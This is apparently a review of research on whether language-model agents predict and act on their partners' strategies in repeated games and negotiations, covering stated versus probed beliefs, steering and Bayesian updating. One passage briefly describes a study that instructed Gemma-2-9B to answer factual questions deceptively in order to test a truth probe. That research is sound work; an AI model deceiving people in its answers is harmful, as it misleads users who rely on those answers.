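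A more serious doubt is that the researchers obtained the predictions with a separate prompt. In it, the model filled in the partner's move on the latest line of the record. When every earlier line ends with the same move, a model can continue the pattern without any notion of a partner. The high scores show that the model could extract the information from the record, but not that it had done so when choosing its own move. When the researchers rephrased the request to Mixtral as a question, its accuracy fell from 96.7 to 59.6 per cent.

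### Newer models and mixed-motive games

Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), so it doesn't involve mixed motives. Riemer and colleagues then tested newer models and added the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma, using Akata and colleagues' payoffs. In the Battle of the Sexes, the partner always picked football or always picked ballet. An agent that failed to match it lost 10 or 7 points, depending on which one the partner picked, and choosing at random would lose an average of 4.25 points a round.

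| Model | Game | Moves predicted (%) | Loss if it followed its predictions | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B Chat | Rock-paper-scissors | 92.1 | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Llama-3 70B Instruct | Rock-paper-scissors | 72.4 | 0.414 | 0.444 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Rock-paper-scissors | 91.1 | 0.133 | 0.181 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Rock-paper-scissors | 63.7 | 0.544 | 0.074 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | Battle of the Sexes | 94.4 | 0.496 | 2.316 |
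| Llama-3 70B Instruct | Battle of the Sexes | 84.6 | 1.247 | 1.391 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Battle of the Sexes | 93.5 | 0.575 | 1.955 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Battle of the Sexes | 97.2 | 0.233 | 0.126 |

The prompts differ somewhat: Llama-2 completed a text, Llama-3 and Mistral answered a question, and the DeepSeek model reasoned before answering. Even so, the gap between prediction and play clearly depends on both the model and the game. Mistral Large 2 played rock-paper-scissors almost as well as its predictions allowed. In the Battle of the Sexes it predicted just as accurately but lost 1.955 points a round, which means it failed to match its partner in nearly a quarter of rounds. Selfishness doesn't explain this, because a mismatch earns the agent nothing. Llama-3 lost only slightly more than it would have by acting on its predictions, so its main weakness was the predictions.

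The Prisoner's Dilemma results are harder to use. Defection is the best reply to a partner that always makes the same move, whichever move that is, so an agent could have zero regret without looking at the record. Riemer and colleagues propose measuring how much a task rewards adaptation by taking the best response to one partner, playing it against another partner from the same pool, and averaging the loss. This average is 1 point a round for rock-paper-scissors, 4.25 for the Battle of the Sexes and zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mistral Large 2's loss of 0.688 in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore shows only that it sometimes cooperated, which might reflect its disposition. The imaginary player who makes the best reply to the predictions should lose nothing in this game, but Riemer and colleagues report positive losses for it, so those figures are difficult to interpret.

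Tit-for-tat partners make a better test, because the agent's moves now affect what the partner does next. Over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, constant defection against tit for tat loses almost 3 points a round. Llama-3 lost between 2.4 and 2.8 under all nine prompts. Mistral Large 2 lost 2.58 with a plain question but only 0.42 when the prompt included three examples of good reasoning. The tabular learner lost 0.25. The reported loss for the DeepSeek model, 4.789, cannot be right as it stands, because with these payoffs even the worst possible play against tit for tat loses only about 3 points a round.

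In rock-paper-scissors, the equivalent partner played whatever would have beaten the agent's previous move. This made it completely predictable, but most of the models did about as badly as random play or worse. The DeepSeek model lost 0.906 points a round against this partner, and the failure began with its predictions, since it predicted only 38.6 per cent of moves correctly, barely more than it would have by guessing.

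### Giving the agent the prediction

If an agent plays badly because it makes no prediction when it chooses, adding one to the prompt should help. Riemer and colleagues tested this by giving each model its own prediction before asking for its move. In the Battle of the Sexes, Mixtral's loss fell only from 2.518 points a round to 2.082, although 97.4 per cent of its predictions were right. A player who acted on those predictions would have lost 0.182. Llama-3's loss rose from 1.391 to 3.437 when it was given its predictions, although 88.9 per cent of them were right.

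Even when Llama-3 was told its partner's next move, it lost 0.238 points a round in rock-paper-scissors and 1.343 in the Battle of the Sexes. In both games it lost more than the tabular learner, partly because the prompt had not set a goal. When Llama-3 was asked to make the choice that would maximise its points, the losses fell to 0.153 and 0.785.

The rest of the loss seems to come from difficulty reading the payoffs. Llama-3 lost 1.275 points a round in rock-paper-scissors, worse than random play, when the prompt included the rules and the partner's next move but not the record of past rounds. With the record but without the rules, it lost 0.103. The moves were labeled with neutral letters, so the model could not rely on knowing that paper beats rock. It apparently chose by repeating what had worked before and could not find the best reply in a list of payoffs. This is a belief-action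 gap, but the missing skill has little to do with understanding other agents.

### Play that is better than the predictions

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, had the reverse problem, playing well but predicting its partner poorly. In rock-paper-scissors against an unchanging partner, it fell only 0.074 points a round short of the best possible score, so it must have picked the winning move at least 92 per cent of the time. It correctly predicted only 63.7 per cent of its partner's moves. A player who acted on those predictions would have fallen seven times as far short.

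Riemer and colleagues take this result as further evidence that literal and functional theory of mind are separate abilities, but it also casts doubt on their measure of literal theory of mind. A model that wins nearly every round has identified its partner's habit in some form, so its answer to the prediction prompt did not reflect the belief that guided its play. Stated predictions can therefore be much less accurate than the information a model acts on, and they could also be much more accurate, as Llama-2's may have been. Probing the network's internal activity is a more direct way to find out what a model represents while it chooses.

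### A partner who defects once

In Akata and colleagues' ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, one scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in every remaining round. It was almost as unforgiving when the researchers reordered or renamed the options, changed the currency or the cover story, or lengthened the game. The researchers also told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, to test whether it had failed to recognise that the partner was willing to cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds.

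GPT-4's belief was correct, and defecting from the second round on earned it 90 points, while forgiving would have earned it 72, because the partner never retaliates. With advance notice, GPT-4 earned 95, the highest score possible against this partner. Defecting was a bad response only if the aim was to maximise the joint payoff, which is 16 points in a round of mutual cooperation and 10 when one player defects.

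Constant defection is also the equilibrium of this game, since the players know its length, but GPT-4 does not seem to have defected for that reason. Reasoning backward from the last round would have led it to defect from the start, but it opened with cooperation. It cooperated in all ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator and with a copy of itself, even in the last round, when defecting would have earned it 2 more points and its partner could not have retaliated. It also did not change its behaviour when the researchers varied the chance of another round. Its play resembled grim trigger, which happens to do well against a partner who defects only at the beginning.

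GPT-4 did forgive when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. It resumed cooperation in round 3, according to an earlier version of the paper by Akata and colleagues. The added information gave GPT-4 a reason to interpret the defection as an accident, so its earlier refusal to forgive cannot have been a fixed preference for punishment. Against this partner, that more charitable interpretation lowers GPT-4's own score.

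### A partner who takes turns

GPT-4's failure in the Battle of the Sexes is clearer, because it lowered GPT-4's own payoff. The partner alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's preferred option. GPT-4 picked its preferred option every time. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that GPT-4 preferred the other option, it picked that one every time.

As a player, GPT-4 correctly predicted its partner's alternation from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when the prompt described the same game as one between two strangers. Yet it still insisted on its own favourite in rounds 6, 8 and 10, when it could already predict that the partner would choose the other option, and so missed out on 21 points. Insisting might make sense early on, as a way of getting the partner to give in.

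Akata and colleagues then had GPT-4 predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5, as soon as its predictions became reliable, and matched its partner in eight rounds instead of five, which raised its score from 50 points to 71. Unlike Llama-3, GPT-4 could evidently work out the best reply once it had stated its prediction, which its original one-letter answers had not allowed it to do.

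### Does the method work with people?

Akata and colleagues tested social chain-of-thought with 195 people. Each person played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, either against the basic version of GPT-4 or against a version that predicted the other player's move before choosing its own. The researchers told participants that the other player could be a person or an artificial agent.

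| Outcome | Effect of predicting first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person's score, Battle of the Sexes | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.15 |
| Successful coordination, Battle of the Sexes | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.51 |
| Person's score, Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | −0.31 to 0.51 |
| Joint cooperation, Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.42 |

The effects are regression coefficients, so their sizes can't be compared between scores and rates. People scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes when GPT-4 predicted their move first, because the two players picked the same option more often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation was slightly more common, but people's scores did not detectably change. People were also more likely to believe that the predicting version was human.

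Correctly predicting the partner's next move determines the best reply in the Battle of the Sexes, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where whether to cooperate depends on how the partner will react later and on what the agent wants.

### Do the predictions have to be right?

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that social chain-of-thought does not work by giving the agent an accurate partner model. The paper used a 150-round inspection game in which the language model plays an employee who works or shirks, and an algorithm plays an employer who inspects or does not. The game is largely competitive, since the employer wants to catch the employee shirking. The algorithm tracks the employee's habits and accounts for what the employee expects it to do.

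Having the models predict the employer's choice first raised the average payoff of all three that were tested with and without this step. GPT-4.1 went from 18.5 to 27.8 cents a round, DeepSeek's chat model from 18.0 to 25.1, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4. Yet only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were significantly worse.

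The change in habits offers a better explanation. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4 per cent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8 per cent, and an employer who tracks its employee can easily catch one who almost always shirks. When the models predicted first, they worked in 39.6 and 46.6 per cent of rounds. Across the eight groups of players, including people, those who switched between working and shirking more often also tended to earn more. Asking for a prediction may therefore have helped mainly by breaking the habit of near-constant shirking, which would have made the models harder to exploit even when their predictions were wrong. A rise in payoff after such a prompt is weak evidence that the agent has understood its partner, unless its predictions are also accurate.

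GPT-5 did not need to be told to predict first. It reasons before answering by default, and with the ordinary prompt it earned 26.6 cents a round, about as much as people did. Sohail and colleagues also had it play rock-paper-scissors against algorithms with three depths of reasoning, from order 0 to order 2. It outscored people at every depth, and its average score rose slightly as the opponent's reasoning got deeper, while people's fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell steeply. Predicting first halved DeepSeek's decline but left its overall score unchanged.

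The comparison with people slightly favors the models, because their prompts always contained the last ten rounds, while people had to rely on memory. Sohail and colleagues also estimated how deeply each player believed its opponent was reasoning. GPT-5's estimated beliefs were more accurate than people's, but among players of the same kind, those who adapted to the right depth more often did not score reliably higher. These estimates come from a mathematical model fitted to the players' moves. That mathematical model assumes that players act on their beliefs, so it cannot show whether a player believed one thing and did another.

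### Frontier models as opponents

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models can at least sometimes exploit what an opponent's past moves reveal. It compared four models, which played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots, with 411 people who had faced the same bots. Some bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last one. Others looked for patterns in their opponent's moves and played to counter them.

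Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did. Against the rule-following bots, the models reached a near-optimal win rate sooner than people, who eventually reached a similar one. No player could exploit the most complex of these bots. Against the two toughest pattern-seeking bots, people won less often than they would have by playing randomly, while the three models won slightly more often. In earlier experiments with ten-round games, GPT-3.5 played no better than random and GPT-4 played worse than people, so models have improved a lot in a few years.

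To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly write and revise programs and keeps the ones that score best. A program scored well if it was simple and accurately predicted a player's next move in games it had not been fitted to. For each kind of player, the researchers then picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

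Each chosen program combined a record of how much each move had earned with a model of the opponent. The program for people tracked only how often the opponent had played each of the three moves. The programs for the two Gemini models kept a three-by-three table of how often each move followed each possible previous move, and the program for GPT 5.1 had a table of 27 entries. A program with a larger table can detect more complicated habits, which fits the language models' higher win rates.

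Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about behaviour, not descriptions of what happens inside the networks. They did not ask the models for predictions, so they could not measure a belief-action gap directly. But the three strong models' win rates came close to the optimum against most of the rule-following bots, and a large gap would have kept those rates low, so any gap must be small for these models in this game.

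In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that knows its partner's next move needs only one more step to find the best reply. In a mixed-motive game against a partner playing tit for tat, it must also consider how its own move will affect the partner's later moves. None of the programs that AlphaEvolve found represented an opponent who was also modelling the player, so the results don't show how well frontier models handle partners who adapt to them.

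The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, won less often than people, and its win rate fell as the games went on. This model also cooperated less with a longer record in Liu and colleagues' trust game. Rock-paper-scissors is purely competitive, so unwillingness to cooperate cannot explain the fall in its win rate. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble combining the information in a long record, which would leave it with a worse picture of its opponent after 300 rounds than after 50.

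## What do the model's internal representations show?

The DeepSeek model that was better at playing rock-paper-scissors than at predicting its partner's moves must have picked up something about its partner that its stated predictions left out. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can look for such unstated beliefs inside the network. Sobotka and colleagues did this with three open models from 2024 and 2025, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in work they posted in May 2026 and have since revised.

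### Reading a belief from the network

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe estimates something about the game by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes linear probes as a test of what information the activations contain.

To probe for the partner's strategy, Sobotka and colleagues simulated matrix games (games defined by a payoff table) in which the partner played action A with a fixed, randomly drawn probability. They showed the model the payoffs and up to 30 rounds of play, and saved its activations as it produced its next move. They trained the probe on 65 per cent of 4,000 such games to predict the partner's true probabilities from these activations, and tested it on games it had not seen. The probe's output is the probed belief.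 To get the stated belief, they ended the same prompt with a question about the partner's strategy instead. Das and Dube also asked for beliefs, but in the middle of the model's reasoning.

The study included two other games. In a poker variant, three players each hold one secret card from a deck of 20 and bet over three rounds. In The Chameleon, four players see the same list of 16 words. Three know which word is secret, but the fourth, the chameleon, does not. The others do not know who the chameleon is. Each player says one word in turn, and then all four vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping the vote or, if caught, by guessing the secret word.

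Both of these games are purely competitive between the sides. The matrix games can have mixed motives, because the researchers usually drew each player's payoffs separately. But the partner in those games ignored the payoffs and chose its moves with fixed probabilities, so it had no intentions for the model to infer.

### Probed beliefs against stated ones

The probes estimated the partner's strategy, the Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum matrix game, an opponent's poker card, the secret word, and the identity of the chameleon. Probed beliefs were more accurate than stated ones for everything except the secret word.

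That exception is not very surprising, because the game requires a caught chameleon to name the word, and models are good at this. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025), six models each played 100 games against copies of themselves. GPT-5's non-chameleons caught the chameleon in 64 per cent of games but won none, because the chameleon guessed the word every time. If the three non-chameleons had agreed to say nothing informative and always vote for the first speaker, they would have won 23 per cent of games, because they would have caught the chameleon in a quarter of them and left it a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the word.

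The comparison between probed and stated beliefs favours the probe. Suppose a partner has played one round and chose A. The researchers drew partners' probabilities of playing A uniformly, so the best estimate of this partner's probability is two-thirds. A probe can learn to make such estimates from thousands of labelled games. The model has no labelled games and no information about how the researchers chose its partners, so it might reasonably answer 100 per cent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) raises the general objection that training a probe on labels adds outside information, which makes it harder to interpret the probe's output as the model's own belief.

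### Combining several inferences

Sobotka and colleagues also told the models that their partner was one of two types, and varied how many steps it took to tell the types apart. In the one-step version, the prompt gives each type's probability of playing A, for instance 0.28 and 0.63. In the two-step version, these probabilities differ between red and blue rounds, so the model must account for each round's colour. The three-step version gives two payoff tables instead of probabilities. The model must work out the equilibrium of each table, estimate the partner's strategy from the record, and decide which equilibrium that strategy matches better.

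For the larger models, the probe identified the type more than 75 per cent of the time with one step and less than 65 per cent with two. With three steps, accuracy fell further or stayed about the same, and was sometimes close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The three-step task may be harder partly because the evidence is weaker. In one of the study's example prompts, the partner plays A with a probability of about 0.51 in one equilibrium and 0.70 in the other. After 14 rounds, a perfect reasoner could tell these two types of partner apart about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent in the one-step example. Weaker evidence explains the drop from one step to two less well, because a second pair of probabilities makes it more likely that at least one pair separates the types, and the frontier reasoning models tested later did better with two steps than with one.

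In a further test that supplied the payoff tables in all three versions, Llama chose the best response most often in three-step games (94 per cent), even though the partner's type was hardest to decode from its internal representations in those games. It may have responded directly to the partner's past moves without first identifying the partner's type.

### Memory and updating

By round 15 of a matrix game, Llama's activations retained the partner's first and latest moves more clearly than those in the middle. A probe learned to decode the first and latest moves almost perfectly in about 20 passes through the training data, but took longer to learn the middle ones. Sobotka and colleagues point out that a partner could exploit this by cooperating at the start, defecting in the middle and cooperating again near the end.

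They also tested whether the models revised their beliefs by Bayes' rule. For two possible types, the rule is easiest to apply to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one type divided by the probability of the other. Each new move should change the log-odds by

log(probability of the move under type 2 / probability of the move under type 1).

For example, an agent might think its partner is equally likely to be type 1, which plays A with probability 0.28, or type 2, which plays A with probability 0.63. If the partner plays A, the log-odds of type 2 should rise by log(0.63/0.28) = 0.81, which takes the agent's belief in type 2 from 50 to 69 per cent. If the probed belief rises only to 60 per cent, the log-odds have risen by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, half as much as they should.

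*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which is the correlation, over many such updates, between the observed changes and the changes that Bayes' rule requires. An agent that always updates by half the right amount still has a perfect coefficient of 1, so the size of the updates has to be measured separately, by the slope of a line fitted to the same data. For this agent, the slope is 0.5. Imran and colleagues tested models without chat training, with up to about 14 billion parameters. The coefficient rose with model size, but every model updated too little.

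In Sobotka and colleagues' matrix games, the slope for Llama's probed beliefs started at about 1 and later fell below 1. The coherence of probed beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in these games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Stated beliefs were less coherent than probed beliefs at the start and also became less coherent over time.

A drift of this kind could occur even if the model forgets nothing. A model that tracks the partner's average behaviour would react less and less to each new move, although a move in round 15 is as informative as the same move in round 3 when the partner's type is fixed. One more A raises the average by 17 percentage points after one A in two rounds, but by only 3 points after seven in 14. Whether or not the model forgets, an agent that updates like this will be slow to correct an early misjudgement.

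Models can also update too much. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B for its beliefs during two-player poker. Its updates were three to six times too large and almost uncorrelated with the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). The two results don't contradict each other, because these were stated beliefs in a different game, but they make it hard to name a single bias to correct.

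### Changing the belief from inside

If a probed belief guides the model's moves, changing the belief should change the moves. Sobotka and colleagues tested this with activation steering. While the model ran, they added a multiple of the probe's weights to its activations, which pushed the probed belief towards a different partner strategy without altering the prompt. They then checked whether the model's move probabilities came closer to those it showed when the partner really had that strategy. In the matrix games this happened in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, steering did no better than chance.

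The models may have made little use of their beliefs, or the probe's weights may have been a poor way to change those beliefs. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report evidence that makes the second explanation plausible. They studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They split the model's activations into separate features, removed some of these features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed 13 to 27 per cent of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. A probe can therefore rely heavily on features that have little effect on what the model does.

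Steering worked better in The Chameleon when Karabag and colleagues derived the direction from behaviour, taking the difference between Llama's activations when told to give revealing clues and when told to give cryptic ones. When they steered towards cryptic clues, captured chameleons guessed the secret word 48 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent. Instructing the model to be cryptic lowered the rate only to 68 per cent. Steering also raised the non-chameleons' win rate from 6 to 11 per cent, still less than half of what the uninformative strategy would achieve. Because this steering changed how much the model revealed, it does not show that a belief about the partner drives play.

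Researchers have also steered models' expectations of other agents. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a direction in Qwen 2.5-7B for expecting others to be altruistic. Steering along it shifted the model's predictions of how others would treat it in one-shot games, more than steering along the direction for the model's own altruism did. Van Duijn and colleagues describe earlier work on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, in which probes could distinguish what a story character believed from what was true in the story, and steering along the same directions changed performance on theory-of-mind tests. In both cases, the researchers measured what the models said about others, and it has not been tested whether the altered expectations would have changed the models' own moves.

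### How much better could the models have played?

Sobotka and colleagues' main evidence for a belief-action gap measures lost payoff, as functional regret does, and does not depend on steering. In 1,000 matrix games, they calculated the best response to the probed belief and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own move probabilities. The best response would have earned more in about 95 per cent of games.

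That percentage includes games where the gain would have been tiny. A model that gives the better action a 90 per cent probability still earns slightly less on average than one that always plays it. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama closed only 34.4 per cent of the gap between random and optimal play, about what it would have achieved by picking the better action two-thirds of the time in games with equal stakes.

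Some of this loss is unrelated to the partner. When payoffs are random, in half of all games one action is better whatever the partner does, so the agent can choose well without predicting its partner. In one of the study's example prompts, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the partner's action, and action A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that picks A has failed to compare payoffs. Llama-3 sometimes made this mistake in Riemer and colleagues' games, even when it knew its partner's next move.

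Llama's preference for the letter A accounts for another part. It often gave A a probability above 90 per cent when A was the best response to the probed belief, but the probability it gave B when B was the best response was much lower and varied widely. The preference for A persisted when the researchers listed B first, which contradicted their initial explanation that Llama favoured whichever action came first.

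Writing the probed belief into the prompt weakened the letter bias and changed the models' move probabilities considerably, but it did not reliably raise their payoffs. A model given the belief still has to combine it with the payoff table, and much of the loss may occur at this step.

### Does a probe show what the model believes?

A probe may extract information that the network doesn't use. It might also compute the answer from a record of past moves that the network merely stores. To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw history and payoffs, without a language model, and compared it with the probe on Llama.

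This predictor did almost as well as the probe on the partner's strategy, which is unsurprising because a partner's fixed probability of playing A is close to the share of rounds in which it has played A. The probe's success on strategy, the quantity closest to a partner model, is therefore little evidence that the network represents anything beyond a tally of moves. The predictor did no better than chance on the equilibrium and the partner's type, while the probe did well, which suggests that the network had computed some of the information the probe recovered. A stricter control would apply the same probe to a network with random weights, because such a network also mixes its inputs in ways that can make these quantities easier to predict linearly.

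Linear probes can also miss information. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on poker hands and mainly used nonlinear probes to decode its estimates of the game. Sobotka and colleagues therefore repeated the partner-type test with a nonlinear probe. As the number of steps grew, its accuracy fell much as the linear probe's had, so the linear probe's simplicity does not explain the decline.

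*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that accuracy alone does not make an internal representation a belief, and proposes three further criteria: coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Sobotka and colleagues make accuracy their main criterion because the true answer is known in a game. They state that their definition does not assume the model uses the information the probe decodes. They argue that if accurate information is available where the model selects its move and the model still plays badly, it has failed to act on that information. The information seems to be available, since the partner's strategy and type remained decodable in the late layers, where the model selects its move.

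This argument supports only the claim that the networks contained enough information to play better than they did. The phrase "belief-action gap" suggests more, that a model believed its partner would play B and acted against that belief. But the accurate estimate may never have reached whatever part of the network chose the move.

### Newer models

Companies do not release the activations of their closed models, so Sobotka and colleagues could test only the beliefs these models stated. They tested GPT-5.4 mini without written reasoning, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with written reasoning. The two reasoning models stated more accurate beliefs in almost every task and mostly avoided the letter bias. Their updates still drifted away from Bayes' rule over a long game, though more slowly. GPT-5.4 mini did worse with two steps of inference than with one, and it favoured the letter B.

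The payoff comparison covered only GPT-5.4 mini. Responding optimally to its stated belief would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5 per cent of trials in two-action games and 28.1 per cent in three-action games. The 95 per cent for the open models is based on probed beliefs, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is clearly narrower with two actions and widens again with three.

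*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) studies other decisions and also finds that belief and choice match more closely in stronger models. Models answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. One domain was Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify and vote out a secret enemy. Some questions asked for a probability, such as the chance that a certain player was the werewolf, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote against that player. For highly capable models, a single estimated degree of belief predicted both kinds of answer well, and the probabilities they stated were good measures of it. Weaker models were much less consistent.

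These results make it less likely that the most capable models' internal beliefs are very different from their stated ones. But Smolin and Wilder measured consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong about who the werewolf is. The models also judged transcripts of games others had played, so their choices could not affect what a partner did next.

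## Does knowing the other side's preferences help an agent negotiate?

Most partners in the experiments so far followed fixed strategies, so an agent only had to predict their moves. In a negotiation, knowing what the partner wants also helps, because two sides with different priorities can both gain from a trade.

Suppose a buyer and a seller have agreed on the price of a car but not the delivery date or warranty. The buyer gets 8 points for delivery next week and 2 for a full warranty. The seller gets 8 points for giving no warranty and 2 for delivering in two months.

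| Deal | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Next week, no warranty | 8 | 8 |
| Next week, full warranty | 10 | 0 |
| Two months, no warranty | 0 | 10 |
| Two months, full warranty | 2 | 2 |

If the buyer and seller meet halfway on both delivery and the warranty, each gets 5 points. If the buyer gives up the warranty in return for quick delivery, each gets 8. This kind of swap is called logrolling. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which two agents divide three books, a hat and two balls. One agent values only the books and balls and the other only the hat and balls, so they can easily agree on who gets the books and the hat but still have to compete for the balls.

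A deal is Pareto efficient if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The halfway compromise is inefficient because both sides prefer the 8-point swap. But an efficient deal can still be unfair, such as the one that gives the buyer 10 points and the seller nothing.

A side's reservation value is what it gets if there is no deal, so it should refuse anything worse. Suppose this is 4 points for each side. A buyer who knows the seller's priorities and reservation value can ask for quick delivery and half the warranty, which gives the buyer 9 points and leaves the seller with exactly 4. Knowing about the other side can therefore both increase the total gain and help an agent take more of it.

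When price is the only term, neither side can trade a concession on one term for a gain on another. *PieArena* (2026) calls this case constant-sum, because whatever one side gains on the price, the other loses. Price-only bargaining still involves mixed motives, since both sides lose if they fail to agree.

### Telling agents what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery time, model, interior and warranty. In each trial, the researchers drew random weights for both agents, and an agent's utility was the weighted sum of the terms. They rescaled this utility so that 0 was the agent's reservation value and 1 was its ideal contract.

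In some conditions, an agent's prompt also listed the other side's priorities as critical, important or flexible. The researchers ran 100 trials in each condition. The table gives average utilities, with standard errors in brackets.

| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 (0.015) | 0.446 (0.018) | 13 |
| Buyer | 0.666 (0.014) | 0.440 (0.018) | 12 |
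| Seller | 0.719 (0.015) | 0.402 (0.019) | 22 |
| Both | 0.729 (0.012) | 0.419 (0.018) | 14 |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is a difference between two independent averages, so its standard error is √(0.015² + 0.015²) = 0.021. The gain is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be chance. The seller's loss is only 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence that informed sellers did worse.

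The results were similar with DeepSeek-R1, a larger open reasoning model. Informing the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.070, about three standard errors, and lowered the seller's by 0.016, well within chance. Informing only the buyer had no clear effect on either side with either model. The 95 per cent interval for the effect on an informed Qwen buyer runs from about −0.02 to 0.06, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is not.

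Cosentino and colleagues compare these results with an agent that uses its knowledge to push the partner down to its reservation value. That standard is too demanding here because they set each agent's reservation value at the worst contract its limits allowed. A perfect exploiter would therefore have to get its partner to accept almost the worst deal possible.

### Deals that fell through

The utilities in the table appear to be averages over completed deals only, as they are in the study's other experiment. If failed negotiations count as 0, the Qwen buyer's average is 0.566 when neither side is informed and 0.561 when the seller is, so its gain disappears. The seller's average falls from 0.388 to 0.314, a larger loss than in the table. With DeepSeek-R1, which failed about equally often in both conditions, the buyer still gains 0.069 and the seller loses about 0.01.

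The Qwen correction depends on the no-deal rate, which was 13 per cent in one experiment and 5 per cent in another with the same uninformed condition. But under either way of counting, and with both models, informed sellers did not measurably profit from their information.

Almost any contract was better than none, so both sides lost out when they failed to agree. Some of these failures may have happened because the agents misjudged each other's limits. The buyer could pay $20,000 to $45,000 and the seller could accept $25,000 to $55,000, but each agent saw only its own range. A buyer who knows that price is critical to a seller still doesn't know the lowest price the seller is allowed to take.

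### Did the informed agents understand their partners?

Cosentino and colleagues argue that the agents understood what their partners wanted but did not use that knowledge. They used a language model to extract statements about the partner's wishes from each agent's written reasoning. They counted a statement as correct if it named one of the partner's five most heavily weighted features and the right direction, such as a lower price. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right more than 70 per cent of the time.

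However, an informed agent could score well by repeating the list in its prompt, so this measure partly tests reading. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, which Cosentino and colleagues attribute to inference from the conversation. Some of that accuracy may instead come from stereotypes, because buyers in this experiment always wanted a lower price and sellers a higher one. The results show that agents could have accurate information without benefiting from it, but they are weaker evidence on whether agents can work out a partner's priorities for themselves.

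*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on inference. In it, 13 models each haggled over a single price with a simulated partner for up to ten rounds. A fixed program chose the partner's prices according to the partner's secret price limit, its urgency and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). In each round, the model reported its estimates of all three.

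Frontier models' estimates did not improve as the negotiation went on, and some got worse, though an agent that learns from offers and counteroffers should become more accurate. Part of this lack of improvement may be a selection effect, because easy negotiations end early and leave the harder ones in the later averages. The largest errors concerned the partner's stance.

### Concessions without a return

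To find out how informed agents lost their advantage, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. For every feature *f* that the agent's reasoning mentions as something the partner cares about, let *d* be 1 if the agent thinks the partner wants more of it and −1 if less, and let Δ be the change in the offer as a fraction of the range. Then

concession = sum of max(0, *d* × Δ) over the features mentioned.

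A second measure covers the *K* features with the largest weights in the agent's own utility. Let *s* be 1 if the agent wants more of a feature and −1 if it wants less. Then

own gain = (sum of *s* × Δ over those features) / *K*.

For example, a seller who thinks the buyer wants a lower price cuts the price by 0.2 of the range and lengthens the delivery time by 0.1. The concession is 0.2. If the seller's two main priorities are a high price and slow delivery, its own gain is (−0.2 + 0.1)/2 = −0.05.

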